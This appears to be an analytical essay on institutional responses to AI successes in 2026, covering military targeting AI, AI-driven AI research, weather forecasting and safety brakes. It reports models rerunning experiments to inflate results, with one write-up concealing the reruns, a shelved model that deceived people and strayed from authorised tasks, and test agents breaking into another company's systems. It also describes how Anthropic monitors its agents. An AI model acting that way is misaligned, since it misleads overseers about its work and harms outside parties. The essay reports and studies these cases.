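The Pentagon had already weakened several safeguards before the war, so the showcase cannot explain those decisions. In 2022 it launched a programme to reduce civilian deaths, with measures such as mapping where civilians were in real time. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced harm to civilians over the past year. They may be right, but no one has compared similar campaigns with and without the policies. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one by July 2026.

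The January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy's list of possible "blockers" includes testing, certification and software authorisation. Every large bureaucracy has pointless rules that someone needs the power to remove, but a board meant to speed things up could mistake a useful test for a useless one.

The Pentagon's independent test office, whose advice helped stop the Sergeant York gun, lost about half of its staff in 2025 and may shrink further. The latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

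Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not clearly define them. It also sets up a review process for such weapons. The directive fits Maven poorly because Maven recommends targets to people and does not fire anything. It is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so on a plain reading the Barrier Removal Board could waive parts of it.

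A Senate committee proposed firmer rules on 10 June, in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would write the directive's review process into law, so the board could not change it. Operators would need a way to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses, which would provide some of the evidence that is missing about Minab. The draft would also forbid AI from making any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee still supports the technology, and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it. Its draft would assign testing of these systems under realistic conditions to the office that the Pentagon wants to cut.

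*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Brian Hudson, 2026) points out that no rule requires the military to pause or call in independent auditors after a strike that kills many civilians. Stock exchanges do have a rule that pauses trading when prices fall too far. A general halt would be much more dangerous in a war, because the enemy would go on fighting and could try to trigger it. A narrower rule might work, such as one that suspends strikes on fixed sites with old intelligence until someone rechecks them. Delay matters less for these sites because, unlike missile launchers on trucks, they can't move.

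Stanley rejects the assumption that slower is safer. He told a conference that "the way we've always done it" is the riskiest course, and has also argued that people and machines checking each other's work will make fewer mistakes than either alone. His argument is worth taking seriously, since the old methods produced the Belgrade bombing and the faulty database in Minab, and aircrews can die when warnings come too slowly. But testing his claim about error rates would require investigating what happened after each strike. Lewis told O'Connor that without such assessments nobody can say whether the tools are making things better or worse. The cuts to the civilian-harm and test offices make Stanley's claim harder to verify.

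### Anthropic's contract limits

The Pentagon had earlier accepted terms from Anthropic, one of its suppliers, that prohibited the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The January strategy then required officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, and Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using it within six months.

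Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

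The Pentagon has an understandable reason to resist such terms. A government that answers to voters and courts may not want a private company to decide which lawful operations its software can support, especially during a war. The counterargument is that a company may decline to sell a product for uses it considers unsafe, and that there is still little law on military AI.

The limits do not appear to have slowed the military's use of AI much. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have all agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, so the Pentagon can replace Claude, although officials admit that this takes a lot of work. The limits also would not have prevented the strike on Minab, even if everyone had followed them perfectly, because they covered fully autonomous weapons and people approved the strikes in Iran.

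### 1991 and 2026 compared

| Question | Guided weapons after 1991 | Maven after February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the success real? | Yes, though smaller than the publicity suggested | Yes for speed, but how much of the strike total was due to Maven is unclear |
| Did appetite rise beyond the earlier trend? | Probably, in budgets and aircraft | Yes for wartime use, not clearly for users or policy |
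| Did the stakes rise? | Yes, in cities and later against individuals | Perhaps in targeting, through speed and scale, while most new tasks are less dangerous |
| Did the results hold up? | The bombs usually hit their aim points, but some of the targets were wrong | Too little public evidence to say |

The Pentagon's 1993 review cited the Gulf War as a reason for what it recommended buying. In 2026, the strategy, the contract and the rapid growth in users all came before the Iran war. Leaders had already chosen the policy, and the war made it easier to defend. The Pentagon might have slowed down if the bombing had gone badly from the first day, but there is little sign that it needed a success to speed up.

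Maven also differs from guided bombs in that it helps people choose targets. Guided bombs could not correct a badly chosen target, such as the Belgrade embassy. Maven could therefore reduce civilian deaths more than the bombs could, but it could also cause more of them, because one fault in the software or its data can affect thousands of recommendations.

Most of Maven's new tasks are mundane, but it is too early to find that reassuring. After the 1991 air campaign, the riskier uses of guided weapons took years to appear, with the air war over Kosovo in 1999 and armed drones from 2001. The public also waited five years for the GAO's unclassified audit of the 1991 campaign. On the same timetable, an audit of the Iran campaign would appear in 2031, but Feinberg's order gave the Pentagon until the end of September 2026 to make Maven permanent.

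## How have AI laboratories and civilian institutions responded to AI's successes?

AI laboratories give their own systems new work faster than most other institutions do. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

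IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic concluded that Claude led 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part in it from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI alone). "Led" means that Claude did most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervised. No category reached AL5, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work.

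Claude was grading Claude, so the 26 per cent could easily be too high or too low. The rise since February is more reliable, because a lenient grader would have inflated both figures.

Outside evidence also points to a large change. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data and staff. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's conclusions that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. If Claude had finished its 26 per cent of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). If the pace did double, AI probably also sped up much of the work that people still led.

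METR had criticized Anthropic's evidence before. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. But outsiders cannot properly check METR's later assessment. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

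This kind of extension is riskier because a mistake in AI research can end up in the next model. Anthropic relies largely on software to catch such mistakes. In August its monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents before they took effect and blocked roughly 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority.

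Anthropic's use of Claude can be explained without a showcase success. Claude's share of the work had reached 26 per cent three months before the Riemann proof, and Anthropic's staff can see every day whether Claude is useful to them. Competitors are also giving work to their models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, with little guidance.

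### From mathematics to better models

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), has used AI's success in mathematics as a guide to what AI might do for AI research. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he discusses pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. He suggests that "a similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027 (quoted in overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026).

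Pachocki measures progress by log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave each piece of text that actually came next, so a lower score is better. OpenAI tests its models on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next piece a 40 per cent probability, the model at 0.76 gave it 47 per cent, and a model at 0.69 would give it 50 per cent.

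In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

The acceleration is weaker evidence for the avalanche than it looks. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite nearly three years of progress between them, because the measure leaves out all training after the first stage. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The claim about 0.68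 to 0.70 therefore has no record of successful predictions to support it.

Pretraining resembles mathematics in having a clear test of success, since a new method either lowers the score or doesn't. But Lean can check a proof for very little money, while testing a new training method requires a training run, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Even if AI produced thousands of promising ideas, it might still have to wait for computers to test them.

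### Two tests that seem to disagree

Two tests published in October 2026 led to apparently opposite conclusions about whether AI can do AI research. In the first, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their inventions with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

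GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but its method also slowed training. Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent after accounting for the slowdown. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Two newer models, which had probably been trained on the paper, did better but still fell short of the human technique.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This can make even a useless method look effective, because if scores are normally distributed around the true value, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns, so a manager who read only the write-up would have thought that the method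 worked.

AI did better on the other test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how well a researcher chooses and interprets experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight problems and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts and the models only proposed experiments. A fixed AI agent wrote all the code, so good programming could not make up for bad judgement. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

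Jaffe and Sherburn defined efficiency as

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed for a given score ÷ computing time the model needed for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each problem (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an average expert attempt. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, ignoring the time taken to reach them, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.

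Both results can be true because Epoch's test required something new and TasteVal did not. TasteVal gave researchers a fixed problem and a quick, reliable score, and they could do well by combining known methods sensibly. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature, nor did any of the experts' submissions.

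The human standards were also different. TasteVal's experts had 40 hours of computing on a problem somebody else had chosen, while Epoch compared its models with a paper it had picked because the technique worked. Most research ideas fail, and a typical human researcher with 3,000 chip-hours would probably not have matched that paper either. Opus 5.5 is also newer than Fable 5 and Sol, which may explain some of the difference. The separate coding agent is a less likely explanation, because when Jaffe and Sherburn let an older model, Opus 4.8, write its own code, its multiplier barely changed (0.80 instead of 0.84).

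The models showed one weakness in both tests. The best human experts on TasteVal measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. Models also depended on a clear target. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, two models' multipliers fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

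Other evidence fits this division. *rTaste* (2026) reports that agents that proposed small experiments based on a recent paper were worse at judging their own proposals. Epoch also tried models on its staff's ordinary work, from graphic design to planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met about 65 per cent of the requirements.

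A laboratory that followed these results would let AI run and improve experiments that give quick feedback, and leave people to decide what to study. Laboratories seem to be doing roughly that. A METR risk assessment cited in *rTaste* found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets.

### AI weather forecasts

Weather services had their own showcase in 2023, when Google DeepMind published GraphCast, an AI model that produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. GraphCast beat the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. ECMWF, an organisation of European governments, uses a supercomputer to calculate its forecasts from the physics of the atmosphere, and they are widely regarded as the best in the world.

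ECMWF began running GraphCast and other outside AI models every day on its own data and publishing the results as experimental. It also built its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). In February 2025, after more than a year of trials, it made AIFS an official forecast alongside its physics-based one. A second version, introduced in July, produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show how uncertain the forecast is. ECMWF reported that AIFS beat physics-based models by up to 20 per cent on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast.

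Comparing an AI weather forecast with another system's is unusually fair because both cover the same days and can be checked against the actual weather. Forecasters get a new result every day and can check the AI forecast without acting on it. A hospital cannot compare two treatments on the same patient in this way.

Even so, a model can earn a good average score with unrealistic forecasts. Suppose a storm will drop 40 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, and each is equally likely. A forecast of 20 millimetres for both towns is certain to be wrong, but its average squared error is 400, compared with 800 for a forecast that picks one town and is exactly right half the time. AI models that learn by minimising squared error therefore tend to blur storms. ECMWF trained the July version on a score that instead rewards a set of forecasts for covering the real range of outcomes.

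Rare events are harder for AI weather models to forecast. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that ECMWF's physics-based model still did better on record heat, cold and wind, which the AI models tended to underestimate. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun et al., 2025) found that an AI model trained without any strong cyclones failed to forecast the strongest ones. The model did better when strong cyclones were removed from only one ocean, because it could apply what it had learned in other regions. Bad forecasts cause the most deaths in these storms, and even years of daily comparisons include very few of them.

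Keeping both systems guards against this weakness, because forecasters can notice when the two disagree. But ECMWF has not yet faced much pressure to switch off the physics-based system, since AIFS relies on it for its picture of the current weather. The choice will be harder when an AI model can start directly from satellite and ground observations and people question whether governments should keep paying for the supercomputer that runs the older system.

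### Government science plans

Some governments cite AI's successes as a reason to use it more widely in science. Britain's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold's success was well tested. In 2020 it won a competition that compared predictions with protein shapes the organisers knew but had not published. It had learned from protein shapes that biologists spent decades collecting, and most other sciences have no comparable collection.

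Competition explains the American plan better than any single scientific result does. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for science, the Genesis Mission. The order compares the effort to an older showcase, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and presents AI as a race for global dominance. It also gave the department 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem.

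Plans like these increase institutions' willingness to use AI more than they increase the harm its mistakes could do. If AI suggests a useless drug, researchers waste time and money, but the drug still has to pass clinical trials before doctors can prescribe it. Using AI this way would become riskier if governments also let its predictions replace some of the trials.

### Successes that led to caution

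A success can also show that a system is dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's current model. The public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same underlying model.

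AI's success at AI research has prompted calls for a broader slowdown. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the industry should pace its progress. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026) reports that he gave two reasons, one a success and the other a harm. AI had begun to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In a separate statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had already argued that the world should be able to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI.

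Anthropic also has a written threshold for this kind of success. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's safety policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated if its models are improving, or are about to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, thinks it already has. The threshold resembles the engine shutdown limits for twin-engined airliners, which were also set in advance, but the aviation regulator decided whether an airline had met those limits, while Anthropic measures its own progress and decides what follows.

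Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. These tests check whether a system does what its developers intend. The model had reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI was competing hard for customers, so its decision to shelve the earlier model is good evidence that its tests can stop a release. But OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and could have overruled them.

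Laboratories have also let outside evaluators in. In October, Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays. These terms restrict evaluators less than earlier ones did. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and get OpenAI's approval before publishing. None of the evaluators can stop a release, so their influence depends on whether the company, its customers or the government acts on what they publish.

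### Which brakes bind?

The table separates the measures by what prompted them and who could lift them.

| Measure | Main reason | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access to Mythos | Success at hacking | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's threshold for faster research | Success at AI research | Anthropic |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed alignment tests | OpenAI |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Both rapid progress and incidents | The companies, subject to their agreements |
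| Removal of Fable 5 from public access | A US export-control directive | The US government |
| School limits on AI | Concern about pupils' learning | The school districts |

The clearest case of a binding limit on a leading model was a government directive that Anthropic could not lift itself. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reported on 26 June that Fable 5 was still unavailable to the public because of the directive. The limit was temporary for this line of models, since Fable 5.2 is now generally available.

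School districts can restrict their pupils' use of AI, at least in class. Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City had banned students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. These limits differ from the others because AI can do harm in a school by doing a task well. When an essay is meant as writing practice, a pupil who has Claude write it misses that practice, however good the essay is.

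The evidence for and against the bans is thin. A Stanford review, which Education Week described in November, found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A ban on all uses might stop some good teaching along with the cheating. New York's ban could help settle the question if researchers compared its pupils with similar pupils elsewhere.

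Three major bills before Congress would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026. The MONITOR Act comes closest to the drug law of 1962, because it would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some harm their models do to others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

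None of the bills had become law by 4 December. Requiring approval before release would also leave a gap, because a laboratory can use a model for its own research without releasing it. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could cover that use, but most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. By comparison, Claude took six months to go from leading under 1 per cent of Anthropic's research to leading 26 per cent.
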